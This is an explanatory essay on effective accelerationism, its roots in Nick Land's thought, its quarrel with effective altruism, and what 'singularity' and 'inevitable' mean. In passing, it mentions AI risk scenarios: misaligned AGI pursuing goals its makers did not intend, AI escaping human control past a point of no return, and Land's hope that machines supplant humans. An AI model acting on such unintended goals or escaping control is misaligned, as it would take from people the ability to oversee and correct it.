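# Effective accelerationism and the claim that the technological singularity is inevitable

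## What effective accelerationism is and where it came from

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement of technologists, investors and pseudonymous social-media users who want technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), to advance as fast as possible. It began on Twitter (now X) in 2022. Its adherents believe that free markets and unrestricted invention will solve problems such as poverty, war and climate change, and they oppose most regulation of AI. Its founders also believe that this process leads to a "technocapital singularity", the British philosopher Nick Land's phrase for the end point of markets and technology reinforcing each other. E/acc took the word "accelerationism" and several of its ideas from the school of thought that grew up around Land.

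The debate uses several terms from AI research. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems design better AI systems, which then design still better ones. A runaway version of this process would be an intelligence explosion.

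### Accelerationism before e/acc

The ideas behind accelerationism come from French philosophy of the 1970s. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether the revolutionary path might lead further into the market instead of away from it. Land, who taught philosophy at the University of Warwick, took up the idea in the 1990s with a collective called the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit. The magazine *Mother Jones* lists the theorist Mark Fisher, the novelist Hari Kunzru and the dubstep producer Kode9 among the collective's affiliates. The group mixed the French theory with cyberpunk fiction and jungle music, and much of its writing reads more like science fiction than philosophy.

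Land also changed the theory. Deleuze and Guattari thought capitalism dissolves old customs and boundaries but keeps replacing them with new ones. Land rejected the second claim, leaving nothing to restrain the process, and he welcomed the result. He came to see capitalism as a kind of artificial intelligence already at work, with human beings as its temporary material. The philosopher Vincent Lê, whom Science and Culture's *"Accelerating" Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) quotes at length, reads Land as valuing capitalism because it leads to "the human species' extinction" and its replacement by an artificial superintelligence. By the early 2000s the Warwick group had broken up and Land had dropped out of view.

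The word "accelerationism" came later, from a critic. Sources date the coinage to 2008, 2010 or 2014, but 2008 is correct. Benjamin Noys, a professor of critical theory at the University of Chichester who used to blog as Leniency, called it "a term I've coined" in *Accelerationism* (Leniency, 2008), a post of 20 October. He added that somebody might have used it before him, and Roger Zelazny had, in his 1967 novel *Lord of Light*. Noys meant the belief that, since capitalism generates the forces of its own dissolution, its enemies ought to radicalise it, on the principle of "the worse the better". Fisher took up the word the same day on his own blog. His post *Nihilism without negativity* (k-punk, 2008) described one version of the position as "something like a left Landianism".

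Noys gave the term its formal definition in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010). *Accelerated Times?*, a case study that his employer, the University of Chichester, wrote for a national research assessment, dates the coinage to that year, though it also says that blog debates had already shaped the definition. In 2014 he published *Malign Velocities*, a book attacking the idea, which he had disliked from the start. His 2008 post sides with Walter Benjamin, who imagined revolution as the human race reaching for the emergency brake.

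Cunningham (2015) recounts in *A Marxist heresy?* how others then adopted the critic's label for themselves. On the left, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published an accelerationist manifesto in 2013. They wanted to move beyond capitalism by taking over the technology and infrastructure it had built and automating work. On the right, Land had by then moved to China and joined the "Dark Enlightenment", a current of thought that rejects democracy and equality in favour of states run like companies. He saw no way to slow down, and in *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) he described the modern condition as looking like "a brake failure". Far-right extremists have also used the word for violence meant to hasten a racial conflict, which is a different doctrine from the one that reached Silicon Valley.

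### From Twitter conversations to a founding text

E/acc came out of the tech industry rather than academic philosophy. Nadia Asparouhova's essay *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, 2024) gives the fullest account of how it formed. Early in the Covid pandemic, a handful of pseudonymous users began holding late-night discussions on Twitter Spaces, the site's voice-chat service. Many participants worked for large technology companies, which they found timid and bureaucratic, and hid their names to avoid trouble at work. One of them, "Beff Jezos" (a play on the name of Amazon's founder), later recalled his aim: "let's make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes".

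He announced effective accelerationism in a May 2022 tweet that he has since admitted was partly a joke. The first newsletter post appeared at about the same time. Press accounts attribute it to four pseudonymous users, including Beff Jezos and bayeslord, but Beff has credited it to another pseudonymous user, "Swarthy". On 10 July 2022, Beff Jezos and bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points subtitled "A physics-first view". Later readers treat it as the movement's statement of principles.

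The list starts from the thermodynamic claim that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture and use more energy, and it treats life and intelligence as products of that tendency. It describes companies and states as "meta-organisms", each made of many agents. Under capitalism, it argues, these compete for resources, which tend to go to whichever of them is useful to civilisation as a whole. It calls capitalism "a form of intelligence" because capitalism searches for usable energy and turns it into growth. Central planners, in this account, see only part of a chaotic system and rely on crude models of it, and to keep it manageable they suppress the variety it needs to adapt. The list therefore recommends letting the market discover what each new technology is good for.

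A footnote in the *Notes* acknowledges that Land had already treated capitalism as a form of intelligence. The founders also took the idea of the technocapital singularity from him, but did not adopt his wish to see human society dissolve. Beff and Bayeslord want civilisation to grow and spread to the stars, while many who adopted the label have simpler hopes. Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that supporters care about "creating as much human abundance as possible". His remark amused earlier accelerationists. One of them, Xenogothic (2023), criticises e/acc as "a centrist accelerationism" in the post *Effective Accelerationism*.

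The founders broke with Land less completely than Tan's version suggests. The *Notes* disclaim any "particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Beff considers himself a post-humanist and thinks intelligence will have to move into non-biological bodies to leave the solar system. The founders do not hope for the end of human society, but they do not object in principle to machines that succeed us. An investor who wants cheaper energy and faster drug discovery can use the same label without accepting machine successors.

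### The quarrel with effective altruism

The name is a jab at effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists, especially longtermists, who give great weight to the interests of future generations, came to see AI as one of the gravest dangers to humanity. They worry about misaligned AGI, which would pursue goals its makers did not intend, and want developers to proceed carefully until someone knows how to prevent it.

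Catastrophic risk from AI was a minority concern in the industry until ChatGPT's success in late 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit working on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Over a thousand people signed at first, many of them AI technologists. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, issued a statement on the "risk of extinction from AI", which leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed. Asparouhova argues in The New Atlantis that e/acc spread as a reaction to technologists who had grown afraid of their own work before it had done any demonstrable harm.

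The movement's two favourite insults, "doomer" and "decel", date from the same quarrel. A doomer is someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. A decel, short for decelerationist, is anyone who wants technology to slow down. The label groups together people who agree on little, including campaigners for economic degrowth, cautious employees of big companies and AI safety researchers. Someone called a decel may, for example, want every technology except AI to speed up.

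Despite the name-calling, both camps expect AI to become enormously powerful. They differ over how likely it is to escape human control and who should guard against that. Supporters of e/acc generally think the risk of extinction is negligible, and that if it were real, many AI systems competing in an open market would contain it better than a few under government supervision. Not all of them dismiss safety work. Bayeslord, who has complained about being misread on this point, calls "reliability engineering" valuable as long as fear does not set the direction of research.

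The *Notes* are weaker on AGI than on markets. They answer the alarm about AGI by saying that evolution favours higher forms of intelligence, and that a "zombie" intelligence without consciousness would lose out to conscious kinds. Even if both claims were true, they would concern the fate of intelligence in general and would not answer an effective altruist who fears for the people now alive.

Some critics reject both camps. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who often attacks the industry, called the founders of e/acc "absolutely bonkers" in 2022 and complained of their "god complex". *Effective obfuscation*, an essay in the technology critic Molly White's newsletter *Citation Needed*, treats both effective altruism and effective accelerationism as a "thin philosophical veneer" over the ordinary impulses of Silicon Valley. This is a plausible partial explanation of why the labels caught on,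 since either one lets a wealthy investor present a business as a service to humanity, but it does not settle which camp is right about the risk.

### The manifesto and the unmasking

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the browser company Netscape and later of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave e/acc its widest audience. On 16 October 2023 he posted the roughly 5,200-word "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on the firm's website. It argues that a strong society needs growth, that technology is the only dependable source of growth, and that free markets are the best way to find new technology. With this economic argument, readers could accept the movement's conclusions without its physics. Andreessen devotes one section to "The Techno-Capital Machine" and names "sustainability" among his enemies. He closes with a list of 56 "patron saints" of techno-optimism, which includes both Land and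 Beff Jezos.

The following month OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back. Citation Needed dates the mainstream use of "effective accelerationism" to those events. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, told a defence conference that the "move fast and break things" attitude, which she associated with the movement, was "too dangerous" with AI.

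In the same month *Forbes* revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist. The magazine supported the identification with a voice analysis by a forensics centre at the University of Colorado Denver. Verdon had not wanted to be identified, but *Forbes* said that naming him was in the public interest. He had led work on quantum deep learning at Google X, a research arm for speculative projects, according to the investor Joe Lonsdale in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*. He had then founded Extropic, a start-up that designs computer chips for AI around thermal effects. Studio Dirt, a culture newsletter, put his account's following at about 67,000 at the time and called it the most recognisable figure in a movement that supporters describe as leaderless. The account's readers now knew that the best-known advocate of unrestricted AI sold, or hoped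 to sell, hardware for it. He therefore had an interest in the success of his arguments, though this did not make them any worse.

### Where the movement stands in 2026

The New Atlantis named Andreessen, Tan, the Notion co-founder Chris Prucha, the Intercom co-founder Ciaran Lee and the science investor Jim O'Neill as prominent sympathisers in early 2024. Some of them had added "e/acc" to their online profiles. At the time, the movement claimed to stand outside party politics. Tan, who called himself a moderate Democrat, described it as nonpartisan, and its followers split about evenly between left and right in an informal Twitter poll.

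That balance became harder to see after Donald Trump won the presidential election of November 2024. Andreessen had already switched his support from the Democrats to Trump. Venture capitalists looked forward to lighter regulation of technology and mergers, and Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, invoked effective accelerationism by name in his comments on the result. Press reports of the movement's influence on US policy are based largely on the fact that rich and well-connected people who like its ideas also backed an administration that favoured deregulation.

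This is modest evidence that e/acc itself changed anything. Andreessen had other grievances against the Biden administration, including its antitrust policy, its treatment of cryptocurrency (in which his firm had invested heavily) and its proposal for a minimum income tax on billionaires. He might well have made the same choice without e/acc. The movement also had no legislative programme to compare with the laws that were passed; Asparouhova found no agenda in it, and Verdon himself has called it a "meta philosophy". He claims its purpose is cultural. Lonsdale presents it as a counterforce to the "degrowth and doomer movements", a claim about morale in the industry that would be hard to test against any particular law or executive order.

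Verdon still makes the case in public. In 2026 the physicist Steve Hsu published a long interview with him, recorded for the documentary *Machine God*. The interview covers the physics, the quarrel with the doomers and the proposal to pause AI development. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) reports that few people in theoretical debates now claim accelerationism in the older sense, and names e/acc, in "the upper levels of the corporate world", as one of the places where it has resurfaced.

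The label may now matter less than the assumptions its users share with the rest of the industry. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, notes that SpaceX, with a market value of more than $2 trillion, went public in June 2026 on a pitch that relied heavily on AGI or superintelligence arriving soon. She is writing about belief in AGI generally, not about e/acc. She objects that mainstream discussion now treats it as settled fact that AI will transform work, the economy and world politics, and that people "can only adapt".

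## What "singularity" means: five definitions

Some people who expect a singularity mean machines that design better machines, and others mean a moment after which forecasting fails. Mathematicians used the word first, for a point where a function stops having an ordinary finite value. Most current uses fit one of five definitions. These differ on whether AI has to surpass people and whether a singularity has a date, so an argument that a singularity is inevitable under one definition may not hold under the other four.

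### Definitions that require a superior mind

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The article grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963, according to his drafting note, which flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reproduces. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people could. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

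An intelligence explosion in this sense requires a machine that beats the best human minds at everything, including design, and uses that ability to build better successors. A machine could outthink everyone and still fail to start an explosion if each improvement proved much harder to find than the last. Good thought the explosion would follow "unquestionably", and the philosopher David Chalmers later rebuilt this step as a formal argument. Good was less sure that it would end well. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, as long as it was "docile enough" to tell us how to control it. He also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but this doesn't affect the definition, which doesn't include a date.

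Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, popularized the word "singularity". His paper for a NASA symposium in March 1993, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), defined it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The essential cause, he wrote, would be the creation of intelligence greater than ours. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users. People might also connect themselves so closely to computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. He suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building AI from nothing. His definition therefore requires a superior mind, but that mind could be partly or wholly human.

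Vinge used an analogy to explain why prediction would fail. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such experiments much faster than we do would change the world in ways we could not anticipate, just as animals could not anticipate us. He thought science-fiction writers had noticed this first. They used to set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, but now found "an opaque wall across the future" much closer to the present.

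How opaque the wall is depends on the kind of superhuman intelligence. Vinge called a human-like mind running at very high speed "weakly" superhuman, in contrast to "strong superhumanity", which he could not describe precisely. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. People might understand the aims of a weakly superhuman mind quite well, even if they could not keep up with it. They can also sometimes predict a result without predicting the decisions that lead to it. A weak chess player, for example, can be confident that a strong program will win without knowing its next move. Vinge did not treat the wall as completely opaque, since he speculated about minds that copy and merge parts of themselves.

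He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

### Definitions based on growth

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made the singularity famous with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defined it as a future period when technological change becomes so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He set the date at 2045 and kept it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In his account, people merge with their machines and multiply their own intelligence rather than simply being overtaken. The forecast depends on extending trends in information technology. The glossary of LessWrong, a forum for discussion of rationality and AI, lists several, including Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans.

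A steady exponential curve has no special point. If a quantity doubles every two years, it does so in 2045 just as it did in 2005, only from a higher level. Kurzweil chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he wrote, a threshold he thought high enough to transform human life. Someone who accepted all his trends could choose a lower threshold and date the singularity decades earlier.

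A finite-time singularity, by contrast, is a property of the curve itself. A growing quantity has one at time *T* if it rises above every bound as *T* approaches. The simplest case is *x*(*t*) = *C* / (*T* − *t*), where *C* is a constant. Each time *x* doubles, the time left before *T* halves. If one doubling takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Exponential growth, however fast, has no such singularity, because the quantity is still finite after any finite time.

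People have applied the word "singularity" to history since at least the 1950s. In a memoir of his friend John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Ulam was paraphrasing, in a text published after von Neumann's death, and the passage contains no equation, date or thinking machine. Vinge, who quotes it, remarks that von Neumann still seems to be thinking of normal progress. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function behaves especially wildly. Von Neumann certainly knew that meaning, but nothing in the recollection shows that he had a particular function in mind.

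No one could observe an infinite quantity in an economy or a computer. When a physical theory gives an infinite value, physicists usually conclude that the theory no longer applies there. Carrigan's *Accelerating into the singularity* quotes the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who describes a singularity in physics as a point where "mathematics breaks down and our capacity for comprehension along with it". A finite-time singularity in a growth equation is therefore best read as a sign that actual growth will depart from the curve before *T*. We can't tell from the equation alone whether growth will then level off gently, collapse or give way to a new kind of growth.

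Land's essay "Meltdown" (1994) describes a technocapital singularity in the present tense: "Earth is captured by a technocapital singularity". He dates the capture to the Renaissance, when new methods of calculation and ocean navigation combined with trade. Since then, on his account, markets have funded machines and machines have enlarged markets, each speeding up the other and breaking down the social order around them. Land expects this process to produce machine intelligence, but the process began centuries before any existed. Vincent Lê still defends a similar view. His *Capitalism as Singularity* introduces a 2023 interview in which he discusses "why the technological singularity has already happened".

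Land's technocapital singularity has been under way for about five hundred years, but e/acc founders Beff and bayeslord place theirs at the end of a process. They describe it as the "asymptotic limit" of the process by which civilisation adapts to capture more energy. In mathematics, a quantity can approach a limit without ever reaching it, so their singularity may never arrive. The definition does not specify which quantity approaches a limit, or whether the limit is a ceiling or unbounded growth.

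Verdon has since clarified his view under his real name. In *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how far away a singularity was, and Verdon doubted that one would happen at a single point in time. He said growth has to stay inside the light cone, the region that can be reached without travelling faster than light. The volume of that region increases with the cube of time, so even a civilisation spreading at close to the speed of light would take longer and longer to double its resources. He also rejected the idea that human-level AI would suddenly learn to build things atom by atom, because learning to control matter takes many experiments, or simulations accurate enough to replace them, and both are expensive. Verdon, the best-known advocate of the technocapital singularity, therefore does not believe in a finite-time singularity, and he expects any intelligence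 explosion to be slower than many of his opponents fear.

### How the meanings run together

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and one of the first to warn that superintelligence could be fatal, complained in 2007 that people were mashing these ideas into "Singularity paste". His essay "Three Major Singularity Schools", published that year on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, separates three schools: Accelerating Change, with Kurzweil as its main advocate; the Event Horizon, which he credits to Vinge; and the Intelligence Explosion, where he puts Good and himself.

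Yudkowsky gives each school a modest core claim and a strong claim. The core claims support one another: technological progress speeds up further progress, minds better than ours would make the future very strange, and such minds could go on to improve themselves. The strong claims conflict. Strong Accelerating Change holds that progress follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions fairly precisely. Strong Event Horizon holds that nobody can predict anything after superhuman intelligence arrives, which rules out dating inventions beyond that point. Strong Intelligence Explosion also contradicts the smooth curves, because it holds that each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, so progress accelerates until it runs at the speed of electronics. Extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 therefore contradicts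 the strong claims of both Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion.

These definitions were mixed early on. Vinge's paper quotes Good's explosion and Ulam's recollection within a few paragraphs of each other, and it bases its forecast for 2005 to 2030 largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, the kind of evidence Kurzweil uses. Vinge combined the three notions because he thought hardware trends would lead to superhuman minds, which would lead to a runaway. But these are predictions about cause and effect, any of which could be wrong, and they don't make the three notions mean the same thing.

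Yudkowsky's scheme leaves out the finite-time singularity and Land's technocapital version, and neither fits it well. A population of bacteria could follow a finite-time curve for a while without any intelligence, and markets and machines could reinforce each other for centuries without producing a mind better than ours. Yudkowsky also set a useful minimum standard, that a theory of the singularity should have premises and a conclusion as well as a definition. He used it against the Extropians, an early transhumanist group who had defined the singularity as the time when technological development is at its fastest, just before it slows down, by asking what would follow from reaching that point. One can ask the same question about e/acc's "asymptotic limit."

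Only Good's definition strictly requires an AI that vastly surpasses human intelligence. Vinge's requires a superior intelligence, but enhanced people could qualify. Kurzweil's general definition requires very rapid change, though his forecast for 2045 also includes enormous machine intelligence. The finite-time and technocapital definitions do not require a superior intelligence.

### Three imagined worlds

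Three imagined worlds make the differences between these definitions easier to see. In the first, AI ability doubles every four months indefinitely. In the second, AI begins to improve itself, surpasses its makers within weeks, and then permanently stops improving at ten times human ability. In the third, AI reaches human level and stays there, but companies run so many copies of it that the world economy grows by 30% a year.

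| Definition | Endless doubling | Runaway, then a halt | Human-level AI, 30% growth | What would refute its prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes, if the machines design their successors | Yes | No | Machines far better than people at design fail to build better machines |
| Horizon | Yes | Yes, less clearly if the AI is only faster | No | Superhuman minds arrive and people forecast events as well as before |
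| Accelerating change | Yes | No | Partly | The trends flatten, or 2045 passes with human life much as it is now |
| Finite-time singularity | No | No | No | Growth rates stop rising as the quantity grows |
| Technocapital singularity | Only if markets drive it | Only if markets drive it | Yes, in Land's sense | Technology and markets stop reinforcing each other; the "asymptotic limit" has no clear test |

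Endless doubling every four months means an eightfold gain each year and about a billionfold gain in ten years. That would meet Kurzweil's definition, provided the gains reached the rest of human life, and it would soon put machines well beyond Vinge's horizon. People could still predict the ability of next year's AI, but not what it would invent. There would be no finite-time singularity, because the doubling time never shrinks. Whether this counts as Good's intelligence explosion depends on who produces the doublings. If human engineers somehow produced all of them, the world would contain ultraintelligent machines without an intelligence explosion.

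The world in which AI runs away and then halts is close to what Good described, since machines improve machines and leave people behind. It falls short of Yudkowsky's strong version because that requires minds "orders of magnitude" more powerful than ours, and a factor of ten is only one order of magnitude. The sudden jump and the halt both break Kurzweil's smooth curves. Whether this world fits Vinge's definition depends largely on what "ten times" measures. If it measures speed, the result would be weak superhumanity, and people might still follow some of what it did. The climb could resemble a finite-time curve for a few weeks, but ability would never exceed the ceiling.

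A permanent ceiling is a strong assumption, because a halt in self-improvement might be temporary. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes explosions driven by better software alone, by better software and AI-designed improvements in chips, and by both of these plus improvements in chip production. Hardware improvements are slower, partly because new factories take a long time to build. Self-improvement could therefore stall when the easy software gains ran out and resume once better hardware arrived, so a pause of several years would not by itself show that the explosion was over.

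At 30% a year, the economy doubles about every two years and eight months and grows almost fourteenfold in a decade. That would transform human life by any ordinary standard, so Kurzweil's general definition partly fits, although the scenario lacks his vastly more intelligent machines. Land's definition fits best, because market spending funds more AI and the AI enlarges the markets. Vinge considered a similar outcome and refused to call it a singularity. Without superhuman minds, he wrote, "we would get a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

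None of the three worlds satisfies all five definitions, and no two definitions give the same verdict in all three worlds. An argument that competition makes rapid economic growth unavoidable may support Land's singularity without supporting Good's.

The definitions also differ in whether they could be proved wrong. Vinge described what failure would look like. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers assumed, he wrote, the hardware of the early 1990s might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Engineers would then be unable to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, the improvement curves would level off in the early 2000s, and nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably see the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. Kurzweil named a year. The *Notes* give neither a year nor a quantity to measure, so however long we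 wait, we could not show that the asymptotic limit isn't coming.

### Singularities already in progress

Technology executives have begun to describe the singularity as already under way. Sam Altman's June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" opens with the claim that "we are past the event horizon". The image comes from Vinge's side of the debate, but most of the essay is closer to Kurzweil. Altman thinks people will come to treat astonishing advances as routine, and then as the minimum they expect. He argues that people living through the change will find it manageable because an exponential curve looks vertical ahead and flat behind from every point on it. He also describes existing AI tools that help researchers build better AI as an early, "larval" form of self-improvement, which is a cautious reference to Good.

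These ideas do not fit together well if "event horizon" has its strong meaning of a point past which all prediction fails, because Altman goes on to forecast what AI systems and robots will be able to do in particular years. His position is coherent only if he means that the process has become irreversible. That is a different claim, and a smooth curve does not support it.

Elon Musk went further in January 2026 and declared that humanity had entered the singularity. Whether he was right depends on the definition. In Land's sense, the singularity began before Musk was born. By Kurzweil's forecast, Musk's declaration would be about nineteen years early, though Kurzweil always described a period of change rather than a single day. Good's definition requires machines that far surpass every human mind at every intellectual task and design their own successors, which is far beyond AI that helps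 an engineer write software faster. Verdon counts Musk as an ally. In the interview with Hsu, he calls SpaceX's pitch "straight up e/acc gospel" because it includes plans to surround the sun with satellites that collect its energy.

### Verdon's black hole

In mid-2026, Verdon, who once worked on black holes, told Hsu that what people call AGI or the singularity is a "coordinate singularity", like the edge of a black hole.

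A coordinate singularity is a fault in the coordinates used to describe a place, rather than in the place itself. Every line of longitude meets at the North Pole, so the pole has no longitude of its own, but the ice there is ordinary, and a map with different coordinates can avoid the problem. Something similar happens at the horizon of a black hole, the boundary from which nothing can return. A non-rotating black hole of mass *M* has a horizon of radius *r*ₛ = 2*GM*/*c*², where *G* is the gravitational constant and *c* the speed of light. For the mass of the sun, that is about three kilometres. The standard formula for distances near the black hole divides by 1 − *r*ₛ/*r*, where *r* measures how far out a point is. This expression is zero at the horizon, so the formula gives infinity there.

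For some years physicists disagreed about whether anything dramatic happens at the horizon. They settled the question by looking at the curvature of space and time, which does not depend on the choice of coordinates. One standard measure of curvature is proportional to *M*²/*r*⁶. This is finite at the horizon, and small there if the black hole is very large. It becomes infinite only at the centre, where *r* is zero. The infinity at the horizon comes from the coordinates and disappears in a better set, but the infinity at the centre remains in every set. Shanahan is referring to the singularity at the centre when he compares history to a black hole.

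A distant observer watching someone fall into a black hole sees them slow down and fade, but never sees them cross the event horizon. The person falling crosses it in a finite time by their own watch and, if the black hole is large enough, feels nothing unusual. Verdon applies this to AI. He argues that the human level looks special because we have measured intelligence on a scale built around human abilities, and that progress through it will feel smooth to those who live through it. In his view, human-level AI is only the beginning, and machines will still have to master ordinary physical movement, then biology, and eventually matter at the quantum scale.

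This is a large concession for the founder of a movement that set out to hasten the technocapital singularity. If the comparison is right, nothing sudden happens when AI passes human level, and the milestone matters mainly because humans chose to mark it. That makes Vinge's definition much less dramatic. The comparison also fits what Verdon says later in the same interview, that people who expected human-level AI to improve itself "overnight" had not understood the thermodynamic limits on computing. He expects progress to level off for a while because nobody can build enough nuclear reactors to power ever more of the present kind of chip. He hopes that new kinds of computer, such as his own company's, will restart it.

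The comparison also partly supports his opponents. A change of coordinates removes the infinity at the horizon, but the horizon is still a point of no return, as Verdon himself calls it. Inside it, every possible path into the future leads towards the centre. Someone who crossed the horizon of the black hole in the middle of our galaxy would perhaps notice nothing, but would reach the real singularity in about a minute. Verdon mentioned that singularity and put it aside as "a different story". Many people who worry about AI fear a smooth passage past a point of no return, because nobody would get a clear warning in time to turn back.

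The black hole analogy shows how a change could be both gradual and irreversible, but we cannot learn from the physics whether AI development has a point of no return. General relativity explains why nothing escapes from a black hole, and Verdon does not offer a comparable law for technology in this passage. Whether AI development is irreversible depends on what governments and companies can still do about it.

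## What "inevitable" means, and what accelerationists claim

Someone who calls the singularity inevitable may mean any of four things, and evidence for one of them can be useless for the rest:

- Eventual arrival: a singularity will come at some time if technological development does not stop.
- Unpreventable: no person, state or coalition could stop it, even by trying.
- Fixed timing: human choices cannot much change when it comes.
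- Fixed outcome: human choices cannot much change what the world is like once it has come.

An event can be certain and unpreventable even if its timing and consequences are partly up to us. Everyone dies, and no doctor has found a way to prevent it, but smoking heavily can bring death forward, and writing a will can change what happens afterwards.

Each of the four can also hold while the other three fail. Britain will hold another general election, although Parliament could postpone it for ever, the prime minister picks the date and the voters pick the result. Nobody can stop a geological fault from slipping, but a given fault may never slip again, engineers who pump water underground can set off an earthquake early, and building codes affect how many people an earthquake kills. Astronomers may know exactly which day an asteroid would hit the Earth without knowing whether it will, and they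 may hope to deflect it or to move people out of its path. A council can decide whether and when to dynamite a tower block, but if it does, the result will be rubble.

All four claims require more than physical possibility. Physics allows a bridge from Ireland to Canada, but nobody expects one to be built. A proof that machines could in principle outthink people would remove one reason to doubt that they ever will, but we still would not know whether anyone would build them.

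Calling superintelligence highly probable is also different from calling it unpreventable. A forecaster who puts the chance of superintelligence by 2060 at 95% may think that governments could stop it but won't try. If the major powers signed a treaty to stop it, the forecaster might lower that estimate to 50%. If superintelligence were unpreventable, the treaty would make no difference to whether it came.

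A precise date does not make the timing fixed, either. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI around 2029 and the singularity in 2045 (Fortune, 2026), but both could come later.

### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) stated a general version of the eventual-arrival claim, covering all technology, in *The Future of Humanity*. He called it the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A possible technology is one that physical laws and material constraints allow, whether or not anyone can build it yet.

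Bostrom argues that even if nobody funds work on some capability, progress elsewhere still brings better instruments and theories. Eventually somebody reaches the capability by an indirect path, or the neglected path becomes so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Funding decisions can therefore make some capabilities come sooner, but in his view they do not change which ones people have in the long run. He allows that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time and place, or a slow trickle of inventions might replace it.

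He also explains how the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too hard to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continued. A permanent ban on superintelligence, in a world that went on doing science, would be a counterexample of this second kind. Anyone who accepts the conjecture and counts superintelligence among the important capabilities must therefore expect such a ban to fail eventually. The conjecture sets no date, so a ban that lasted three hundred years and then collapsed would be consistent with it.

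The conjecture is weaker than the claim that nothing can stop the singularity, because it applies only if development continues. Similarly, "If you keep walking north, you will reach the pole" is true even of a walker who may stop at any moment. Bostrom says that a person could accept the conjecture and still think that development will cease before it is complete. Human extinction, one of the futures his paper considers, would end it. Someone who is certain of the conjecture but gives research only a 70% chance of continuing for long enough should be only 70% confident that the capability will arrive.

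The condition has to be about research in general. If we counted every successful ban on AI as development stopping, the claim of eventual arrival would be true whether or not AI arrived.

Obtaining a capability is also different from using it, as Bostrom says explicitly. He thinks the results may depend on the order in which technologies appear, the laws and customs of the societies that receive them, the choices of individuals and institutions, and luck. Even if the conjecture is true, humanity could acquire the means to start Good's intelligence explosion and decide not to start one.

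Other people often state the idea more loosely. *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, states that people will eventually obtain "all technological capabilities allowed by the laws of physics". Because this version omits the words "important" and "basic", a single useless device that nobody ever built would refute it.

Bostrom now treats the timing of superintelligence as something to choose. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026), his 2026 working paper "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" makes a mathematical case for cautious acceleration. Looking for the best timing would be pointless if the timing were fixed.

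### Land, the *Notes* and Andreessen

Land makes the most sweeping claims. The "brake failure" he described in 2017 implies that nobody can stop the process or even slow it. In May 2026 a writer for CounterPunch, a left-wing American magazine, summarised Land's core idea as being that superintelligent AI is inherent in technological capitalism and "ultimately can't be stopped". On this reading the system drives itself, and human values don't affect where it goes. Land also predicts the outcome in his best-known sentence, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", though he gives no year.

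In *Where Is This All Heading?* (2024), a post for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, Samuel Hammond quotes another of Land's images. Land describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to assemble itself from its enemy's resources. If so, human decisions can't matter much. It is hard to know how literally to take this. The image has some force as a description of how capitalism feels from the inside, but a metaphor about time travel is no reason to think that the outcome is inevitable.

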